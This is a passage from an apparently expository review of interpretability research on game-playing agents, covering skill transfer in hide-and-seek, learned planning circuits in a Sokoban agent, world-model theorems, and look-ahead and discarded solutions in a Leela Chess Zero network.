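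Variety in the environment also mattered. Even one-agent teams went through all six phases when the walls were random, but they reached only two when there were no walls, and the hider sometimes just carried a box around as a shield.

### Five new tasks

A seeker that drags a ramp to a shelter may have learned that ramps get you over obstacles, or just a routine that works only in this game. We can't tell which by watching it play, so Baker and colleagues tested transfer, measuring how well a network trained on one task learns another.

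The researchers compared three starting points: a network trained on hide-and-seek, one with random weights, and one trained on curiosity. The curious agent got a reward of 0.1/√N for reaching a state, where N is the number of times it had been there, so a first visit earned 0.1 and a hundredth visit 0.01. Before training on the new tasks, they reset the last layer of the policy and value networks.

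| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of starting from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move behind walls and remember how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an unknown order, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
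| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as random weights, but slightly slower |

The result for shelter construction is the most surprising, because that task is the closest of the five to what hiders do. The agents had learned over hundreds of millions of games to enclose themselves with boxes, but this gave them no advantage in enclosing something else. OpenAI wrote in a summary of the work that the agent clearly can move objects precisely in its own game but can't use that skill in other contexts without a lot more training.

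Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills are "entangled", so training can't easily separate shelter building from the rest of the game. On this account, the three successes came from reusing general features, such as a representation of where objects are, rather than skills. Tests of agents from each of the six phases support this. On the two building tasks, agents from the first phase, who had never used a tool, did about as well as those from later phases, so skill with tools probably wasn't what helped with the blueprint task. Memory for places did improve across the phases, and agents from the last phase did 20% better on lock and return than agents from the first.

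### Why transfer and decoding can disagree

A decoding test shows only that the network contains the information, which may be usable in just a single routine. In a transfer test, the agent has to use what it knows for a different purpose. Transfer is therefore closer to what people usually mean by understanding, but it measures knowledge less directly because the result depends on how fast the network can learn.

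Agents may fail to transfer their skills for reasons other than shallow knowledge. Resetting the last layer erases the link between the network's representations and its actions, so even an expert builder would have to relearn part of its skill. The new tasks also had no opponents, and a hider may build only when there is someone to hide from. Success is also ambiguous, because any training in a similar world might help, which is why the comparison with curiosity-trained agents is useful.

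The researchers tested object counting by freezing the policy network and training a small classifier on its memory, so the agent never had to act on the count. Agents from the first phase did extremely well, much better than any other agents tested, but agents from later phases lost this ability. Further training made the agents better at hide-and-seek but made the count harder to decode from their memory.

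### When skills do transfer

Agents have done better when the new task kept the old goal. Jaderberg and colleagues tested their capture-the-flag agents on a version without opponents, where two teammates fetch flags. With no further training, the agents averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 44 for agents trained on fetching alone and 9 for the self-play baseline. The hide-and-seek agents' reward fell only gradually as the number of hiders, ramps or boxes rose beyond the range used in training.

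Baker and colleagues predicted that more varied training would produce skills that transfer better. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) provide some support in *Kinetix*, where they trained an agent from scratch on randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. The goal was always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones, but the machinery ranged from cars to walking robots. The agent got 1 point for success and a smaller reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together.

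The trained agent could solve some hand-made puzzles it had never seen, and with further training it usually learned the hardest ones faster than an agent starting from random weights. In one puzzle, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. This goes against the shaped reward, and an agent trained only on that puzzle never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent succeeded on about 5% of its first attempts and became reliable with a little more training. Matthews and colleagues stress that such cases were rare (2 of 74 puzzles). On another puzzle, the general agent learned more slowly than one starting from scratch.

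A small experiment in *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) had the opposite result when an agent trained on one game was given a new goal. Starting a Breakout agent from a network trained on Pong lowered its scores, even though both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle. Variety probably doesn't fully explain the success in Kinetix, because its test puzzles also kept the training goal and reward, whereas Baker and colleagues changed both. Training on the varied puzzles and then testing with a different goal, such as keeping the two shapes apart, would help separate the two explanations.

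## A learned planning procedure in Sokoban

The agents in capture the flag and hide-and-seek had no search procedure, and the studies did not show whether they planned several moves ahead or just reacted well to each situation. The puzzle game Sokoban suits this question better, because a player who doesn't plan soon makes the puzzle impossible to finish. Researchers have trained model-free agents to play it, found plans inside their networks, and worked out much of how one network builds its plans.

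### Why a wrong push can be final

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor. The agent moves up, down, left or right one square at a time and has to get every box onto a target square. When it walks into a box, it pushes the box one square ahead if that square is free. It can't pull boxes, so to move a box left it has to stand on the box's right.

A box in a corner cannot be moved, because the squares the agent would need to push from are walls. A box against a long straight wall can only slide along it, so it cannot reach a target unless one lies along that wall. A box can also block a corridor and cut the agent off from the rest of the level. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

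### An agent with no model and no search

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent on 900,000 levels generated by a program, without any example solutions. The agent got 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off, with a small penalty for each step. These rewards show that boxes belong on targets, but not how to get them there. They can also mislead the agent, since pushing one box onto a target early may block the route for another.

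The network has three layers, each with 32 grids of numbers, called channels, that hold one number per square of the board. Each layer updates the numbers for a square using the squares next to it and a summary of the whole board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It carries its activations over to the next move. This structure is built-in knowledge, since it provides a map of the board and extra time to compute, but it includes no rules of Sokoban, no simulator and no search.

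After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an agent that used an explicit model to simulate future moves solved 84%. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, performance dropped by only 3.5%.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, arguing that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to think. To test whether extra time helped, they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. The agent then solved about 5% more of these levels. The board did not change while the agent waited, so the improvement must have come from further computation.

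The agent also takes extra time without being forced to. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and noticed that it often walked in a small loop before touching any box, although every step reduced its reward. Making the agent wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early loops and raised its success rate by 4.7%. When retrained with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, the agent replaced many of the loops with waiting. In levels it could solve only with the extra time, the agent without that time pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

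### Two concepts that make up a plan

An agent could benefit from extra time without planning, if the time helped it apply some other set of learned rules. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for the plan itself. They trained an agent of the same design for 250 million steps and probed it for two concepts, each of which gives every square a label:

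- Agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square.
- Box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

The label can be up, down, left, right or never. It depends on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the researchers could assign it only after the agent had finished. A probe that predicts it correctly is therefore predicting the agent's behaviour rather than describing the board.

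The main probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. Because most squares have the label "never", the researchers used F1 scores instead of accuracy and averaged them over the five labels, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the raw observation. This baseline is easy to beat, since the raw observation of a single square shows only its contents, while the activations there can contain information from across the board. When the researchers widened both probes to a 3 × 3 patch, the baseline improved considerably but the network's probe barely did. The network apparently stores its plan for each square at that square.

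Over the first 50 million training steps, the probe scores rose together with the number of extra levels the agent could solve when it had time to think. This links the two concepts to the behaviour Guez and colleagues had observed. It also shows that the representation developed with training, unlike two of the concepts in Hammersborg and Strümke's larger chess agent, which came with the architecture.

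### How plans form and change

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded labels as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. While the agent was forced to wait for five steps (15 ticks), the arrows became steadily better at predicting what it would do. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet.

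The network also changed plans that would not have worked. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked access to another box and target. A few ticks later, it had switched to a longer route. In another level, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of them could reach no other target, and the network changed its plan for the other box. It also adjusted its plans when the researchers added a wall partway through a level, and it formed plans even when they had removed the agent from the board.

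Bush and colleagues built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see. The examples therefore show that the network can revise a plan, but not how often it does so in ordinary levels.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They then edited the activations g at chosen squares by adding the probe's weights w for a label:

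new g = g + w

The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test edits to the agent's own route and 200 to test edits to a box's route. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size.

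| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level. This removes one of the main worries about causal interventions, that an edit changes behavior merely by breaking the network. The evidence for box routes is weakest in the first layer, where random edits succeeded surprisingly often and their results varied widely.

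Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried something harder, changing the direction of single pushes in difficult standard levels. The edits produced the intended push 49.3% of the time. Most failures seemed to occur when the new push would have trapped the box, for example against a wall it later had to leave. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%. The network apparently has some protection against bad pushes that editing one square doesn't override.

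These interventions provide evidence that the agent uses what it has learned to represent, which the AlphaZero and Hex studies did not provide. Researchers have also found look-ahead in chess networks, but those networks learned by imitating a search, whereas the Sokoban agent had no search to imitate.

### Where the network stores its plan

A probe can show that a plan is present without showing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of how the network from the 2024 study makes its plans. They inspected all 96 of its channels (32 in each of three layers) and found that many could be read without a probe. For example, if the box-right channel is active on a square, the agent will push a box right from there.

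They classed 59 channels as path channels, which store future moves. Of these, 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent and 29 combine several directions. Among the other 37, eight select the next move, eight mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels represent moves in roughly the next ten steps, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel represents the second push until the first has happened, and then the short-term channel represents it.

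The network extends its plans through kernels, which are small tables of weights that set how much each square's new value depends on the squares around it. In the box-right channel, one kernel passes activation from each square to the square on its right. This extends a path forward from a box, because a box pushed one square to the right may need another push from there. A second kernel passes activation to the left, which extends a path backward from a target. "Turn" kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, but they are weaker, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them.

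These kernels encode part of the rules of Sokoban, namely where a box ends up after a push. The agent learned those rules, at least in this limited form, by playing, without being given them.

### One small level, step by step

Taufeeque and colleagues trace the whole procedure in a level where a box has two equally good routes to its target. A simplified version has nine squares, in columns a to c and rows 1 to 3, numbered from the top. The box is on a1, the target is on c3, b2 is a wall, and the agent can walk on open floor around the edge. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

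1. The network marks the squares next to the objects it sees. The box-down and box-right channels both become active on a1. Near the target, box-right becomes active on b3 and box-down on c2, since either push would put the box on the target.
2. The straight kernels extend these marks. Going forward from the box, box-down spreads from a1 to a2, and box-right from a1 to b1. Going backward from the target, box-right spreads from b3 to a3, and box-down from c2 to c1.
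3. The turn kernels connect the pieces at the corners a3 and c1, so both routes are now complete.
4. The two directions compete on a1, because each short-term channel suppresses the others on the same square. Suppose down starts at 0.6 and right at 0.5, and each loses half of the other's value per update (all invented numbers). After one update they are at 0.35 and 0.2, and after two they are at 0.25 and 0.025. Down has won, and the rest of the losing route fades.
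5. The agent-movement channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand above a1 to push the box down. They also find a path to that square. The channels that select the next move then pick out its first step.
6. After each push, the new position of the box cancels the mark for the push just made, and the rest of the plan remains.

In the level the researchers used, the network settled on a direction within the first two steps. When they set the connections between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active, which confirms that suppression between these channels is how the network picks a route.

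### Pruning a blocked path

A path that grows by simple rules sometimes runs into a wall. Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones. The blocked path therefore fades from its far end towards the last turning point, and an alternative that it had suppressed can replace it. This does the same job as backtracking in an ordinary search program.

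The researchers traced this process in a 20 × 20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight because the straight kernels are stronger than the turn kernels. It hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative values then spread back along the path to the junction, and a new path grew from there in the other direction and connected with the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the negative values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

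They repeated this test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions.

### How much the agent depends on its path channels

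Taufeeque and colleagues also checked whether they had sorted the channels correctly. At every step, they erased what a group of channels had stored and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. The channels could still respond to the board but could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next.

| Channels without memory | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
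| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Erasing more channels would be expected to do more damage whatever they contained, so the middle row compares equal numbers. Erasing the path channels still did about four times as much damage as erasing the others. The other channels also matter, and some may store parts of the plan that the researchers did not recognise.

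In a second test, they edited the channels at 10,000 moves from standard levels to try to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box-movement channels and 53.2% of the time for the agent-movement channels. The second rate was lower partly because the agent-movement channels affect the choice only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing the channels that select the next move worked almost every time, as expected because they are so close to the output.

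The researchers argue that probes had given a less causal picture because they also weight channels that merely correlate with the plan. The evidence for this is good in the case of the agent's own movements, where probe-based edits had succeeded only 20.7% of the time. It is weaker for boxes, where probe-based edits had succeeded 82.5% of the time and the difference from 86.3% is within the margins of error.

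Four more networks that started from different random weights also developed short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, which suggests that the procedure is not an accident of one training run. In the main network, the pattern of suppression between directions had formed after 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

### Where the procedure breaks down

The agent trained only on small boards, and its planning works only on somewhat larger ones. To test it on larger boards, the 2024 study replaced the network's final part, which accepts only one board size, with a simpler readout. The agent solved long zig-zag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on those 16 × 16 or larger, no matter how long it had to think.

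The later study found that this happened because the activation weakened as it spread across a 40 × 40 board, so the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each square passed on 0.9 of its activation to the next (an invented figure), only about 0.2 would be left after 15 squares, which is enough for a small board but not for a large one.

Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the weights of the kernels that update and maintain the plan by 1.2. This let the agent solve zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 version of the level with the blocked path. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 result as 1.4, but the appendix, which describes the experiment in detail, gives 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. A larger factor may do harm by amplifying every path, including the wrong ones. With the invented figure of 0.9, multiplying by 1.2 gives 1.08, which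 roughly preserves the signal, while multiplying by 1.4 gives 1.26, which amplifies it.

The unmodified agent failed on large boards because its connection strengths suited only small ones, even though it had learned a way of building paths that works on boards 16 times the area of those it trained on. Testing only the unmodified agent would have suggested that it had learned much less.

The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change which plan it follows, for no apparent reason.

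### Is it search?

Whether the agent plans depends partly on the definition. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Their agent clearly forms plans and acts on them. It is harder to establish that the agent evaluates them, and the study's evidence for this is mostly examples of revised plans.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter standard for search, which required the network to generate several plans, predict how good each outcome is and pick the best. They could not find a value for each plan inside the network and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search in this sense. In a later study, they come closer to saying that it does, because the strength of a path works somewhat like a value. Targets strengthen paths, obstacles weaken them, and the network keeps the stronger path.

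But that strength does not measure how long a path is, even though every step reduces the reward. The researchers showed this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with both routes already drawn except for the last two squares, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter. The network normally takes short routes because it finishes drawing them sooner, not because it compares lengths. So it evaluates its plans mainly for whether a route is possible, and much less for how good the route is.

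Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The label fits if building and pruning routes to targets counts as optimising, but the evidence is weaker if optimising requires comparing outcomes.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The extension kernels raise the question of whether an agent could have done without knowing how its moves change the board. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently general agent could not. They showed that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can recover a world model, which they define as an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

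The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot pushes a crate on a slippery floor, and each push works with probability 0.7. The robot's goal is to make 100 pushes and have either at most k of them work or more than k of them work, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A competent robot picks the likelier option. For small k it bets on "more than k", and for large k on "at most k". It switches at around k = 70, which reveals the probability of 0.7. The error of an estimate P̂ obtained in this way has a limit:

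|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ limits how far its success rate falls below the best possible. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the model's error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not contain one.

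The theorem does not cover the Sokoban agent, which fails two of its assumptions:

| Assumption | Does the Sokoban agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| The world has finitely many states and fixed rules | Yes |
| The agent sees the whole state | Yes |
| The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation | Only if it always takes its most probable move |
| Every state can lead to every other | No, because a box in a corner never comes out |
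| The agent accepts many different goals and does reasonably well on all of them | No, because it has a single fixed goal |

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of the state. The extended result still requires that every state be reachable from every other and that the agent can pursue many goals, so it doesn't cover Sokoban either.

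Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent plans with it. The Sokoban evidence is narrower but more direct. The network has learned where a push sends a box and that walls stop it, and changing the activations that carry this knowledge changes what the agent does. Whether that amounts to a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many different things, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. By Richens and colleagues' definition, researchers have so far found only part of a model in the Sokoban network, because the kernels describe how paths continue and do not predict the whole next board.

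## Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, and what overrides it

Unlike in Sokoban, a plan in chess has to account for an opponent's replies. A probe could detect threats of mate in AlphaZero's network, which suggests that the network looked one move ahead. Later studies of a Leela Chess Zero network provide causal evidence that it looks several moves ahead. They also show that the network sometimes finds a winning move and then rates another move higher.

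### The network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the strongest network that the Leela project officially supported when the study began, though the project has since released stronger ones. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, but it processes squares of the board instead of pieces of text. Each of its 15 layers has a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

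Information moves between squares through attention, as in the network for 19×19 Hex. Each layer has 24 attention heads, each with a 64 × 64 table containing one weight for every pair of squares. To choose a move, the network scores every pair of starting and target squares, using only the final activations for those two squares. Researchers can therefore examine a single square, or the link between two squares, and have a fair idea of what it should represent.

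Leela's designers built in more knowledge of the board than the Hex agent had. The input for each square marks every other square that some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network doesn't have to discover how a knight moves. It still has to learn when a knight move is a good idea.

As in AlphaZero, the policy learned to match the results of a tree search, but an earlier Leela network generated this network's training games through self-play. Considered alone, this network therefore had domain pretraining, although training across the Leela project as a whole is closer to self-play with a delay.

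The researchers studied the network without its tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen in one pass through its 15 layers. The network still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

### Finding positions that call for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues do not claim the network looks ahead in every position. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move of a line is the first player's second turn.

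They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough to solve those. They also discarded puzzles that the main network got wrong, because there was no reason to expect that network to represent the right line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, it should internally represent the rook's move to h4.

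### Swapping activations between positions

To test which squares held information the main network used, the researchers made small random changes to each position, such as adding, removing or shifting a piece. They kept changes that greatly affected the main network's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. Then they ran the main network on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the right move fell, the network must have been using information stored at that square.

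They measured the fall in log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a move with probability p. In layer 10, swapping the activations at the third move's target square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55, which turns 50% into 37%.

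The square that mattered most changed with depth. In the early layers it was the square where the two inputs differed, in the middle layers the third move's target, and in the late layers the first move's target, which the output uses to score the move. Information about the rook on h4 therefore seems to reach g6 partway through the network. The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, and the researchers are unsure why.

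### Switching off one link

Attention head 12 in layer 12 carries some of this information. A single attention weight in it sets how much the first move's target square draws on the third move's target square. When the researchers set that weight to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less damage.

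It is striking that one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights can matter this much. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, though, and the information presumably has other routes.

Some heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. Each of these heads has weights that resemble the moves of a particular piece, with 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move brings a rook to a new square, the rook heads could identify what it would attack from there. In puzzles whose lines continued past the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from using information from that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect.

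They also trained a probe to predict the third move's target square. It gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c

Here h_y is the list of activations for square y, and h₁ is the list for the first move's target square. The researchers fitted U, V and c, and the probe predicts the square with the highest score. After layer 12, the probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The choice of puzzles made prediction easier, because each puzzle has one clear line and the network had already found the first move. A quiet position with several reasonable plans might have no single third move to predict.

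### How far ahead, and in which positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth turn, so chess players would call looking that far "four moves ahead". Swapping activations at the fifth move's target had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move's target poorly, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

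The type of line matters as well as the distance. Cruz grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found a pattern that seems to hold for the third, fifth and seventh moves:

| What happens just before the future move | Effect of swapping activations at its target |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
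| The player's previous move, the reply and the future move all land on different squares | Moderate |
| The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | Weak |

In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's first reply captured the piece the player had just moved, compared with 47% before filtering, so their averages mostly describe sacrifices. They report weaker effects in the remaining puzzles. Cruz found that head 12 of layer 12 matters most when the opponent takes the sacrificed piece and the player then moves elsewhere. When the first reply landed on a different square, no single head mattered much. The evidence for look-ahead is good, but the simple mechanism applies mainly to sacrifices.

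Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, as search in the strict sense requires. In a separate set of 609 puzzles, Cruz altered squares that mattered to one line, and the network often switched to another. This suggests that the network represents more than one line, but not that it estimates how good each one is. Evidence of such estimates was also the weak point in the case for search in Sokoban. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply to Jenner and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the network has learned to search.

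### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues (revised 2026) studied puzzles that the network gets wrong, which Jenner and colleagues had excluded. They used the logit lens to find which move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. This technique sends that layer's activations to the policy output and sets the contributions of all later layers to zero.

The method involves no training, which is an advantage because a decoder trained to reproduce the network's final answer would tend to hide disagreements between that answer and the middle layers.

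To check that the readings mean something, the researchers had the layers play a tournament against each other. They number the layers from 0, so layer 13 is the last but one:

| Layer | Input | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,117 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

The rating rises at every layer, slowly in the middle and by more than 1,100 points after layer 11. A layer with a low rating may still contain a lot of chess knowledge that the output can't use until later layers have transformed it. But the ratings would not rise so consistently if the readings were random.

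The layers' rankings of the moves have little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12. The network therefore replaces one top-ranked move with another, rather than choosing a move early and gradually becoming more confident in it. Sometimes the move it replaces was correct.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer has the solution as its top choice but the output doesn't. They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to the Lichess puzzles and found 23,601 that the network solves and 8,648 that it forgets. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so the network can finish the winning line if someone else starts it.

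The filters select difficult puzzles, so forgetting is less common among puzzles in general. The full network solved 88.6% of a broader set of 10,000 puzzles. The published figures imply that it forgot roughly 450 of them, about two fifths of the ones it failed to solve. Four other Leela networks of various sizes also forget puzzles.

In one published example, Black can force mate in two. Black's queen captures a piece on f1 with check, the king takes the queen, and Black's rook moves to d1 and gives checkmate. The network's probabilities for the queen capture and for a retreat to c8 change as follows:

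| Layer | Input | 0 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 0.5% | 45.7% | 47.9% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The 45.7% at layer 0 probably reflects a general preference for captures rather than a solution, since that layer also gives 24%, 15% and 13% to the queen's other captures. By layer 12 the winning move has 88%, and no other move has more than 4%. At layer 14, the network's first choice is to move the queen back. Stockfish rates that move as nearly five pawns worse than equality for Black, and every other alternative to the mate also loses.

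### Does the look-ahead fail?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether a breakdown in look-ahead explains the forgetting. Swapping activations at the third move's target again had an unusually large effect. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could use for this test, the effect was larger than that of 95% of swaps at random squares. Probes predicted the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

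When the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 was set to zero, the log odds of the right move again fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the mate-in-two, the probability of the queen capture fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was still raising the probability of the right move, but not enough for the network to choose it.

These results show that look-ahead is active, but not that it produced the earlier layers' solutions. Since 77.9% of the forgotten moves are captures, some layers may have picked the right move only because it was a capture. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and layer 13 still ranked the right move first. Cutting the one link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%.

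Both figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. Still, for more than half of these puzzles, the experiment doesn't show that the solution depended on look-ahead. The claim that the network computed the answer and then dropped it is well supported for many forgotten puzzles, but not for all of them.

### A preference for safe moves

In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the player sacrifices material, and in 76.9% the correct first move gives check. The network replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of cases.

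Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used the concept scores from Stockfish 8 that McGrath and colleagues had used for AlphaZero, but applied them to the moves instead of the activations. For each layer and concept, they calculated:

preference = Σ p(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and c is the concept's score. For example, suppose a layer gives 0.7 to a move that improves the player's king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, while their preference for making threats and exposing the enemy king declined.

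This is only a correlation, so the researchers intervened. They calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the preference for a concept, then pushed the activations along it or against it. The best setting pushed layer 13 against the direction for the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. On the broader set of 10,000, the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Pushing in random directions helped far less.

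Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved, so it did more than release stored solutions. Puzzles reward bold moves, so steering could raise the score simply by making the network favour captures and checks. The researchers tested this and found that concepts more closely tied to such moves steered somewhat better, but three of the four safety concepts worked better than this link would predict.

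The timing of the override is better evidence that the network discards solutions. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the final layer's attention step, so only the last step of that layer removes it. The researchers also recovered some forgotten puzzles by steering at layer 2, but about three quarters of the improvement in those puzzles appeared only in the final layer. Even steering this early therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the override in the final layer.

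### What the value output adds

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the policy chose. This does not by itself prove that the network can identify the better move from the original position, because the researchers have to play each move and run the network again on the new position, which leaves one less move to calculate.

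The network usually misses the win in the original position too. On average, it gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning a forgotten puzzle, compared with 63.0% for a solved one. After the correct move, its estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the mate-in-two, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. The 97.0% therefore shows that the network can recognise a good move once it is on the board, but not that it can identify the move beforehand.

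Tree search uses this ability. When the full program searches 800 positions, it finds the correct move in 97.8% of forgotten puzzles. The override therefore does little harm to the full program, though it is a serious fault in the network alone.

### Having knowledge and acting on it

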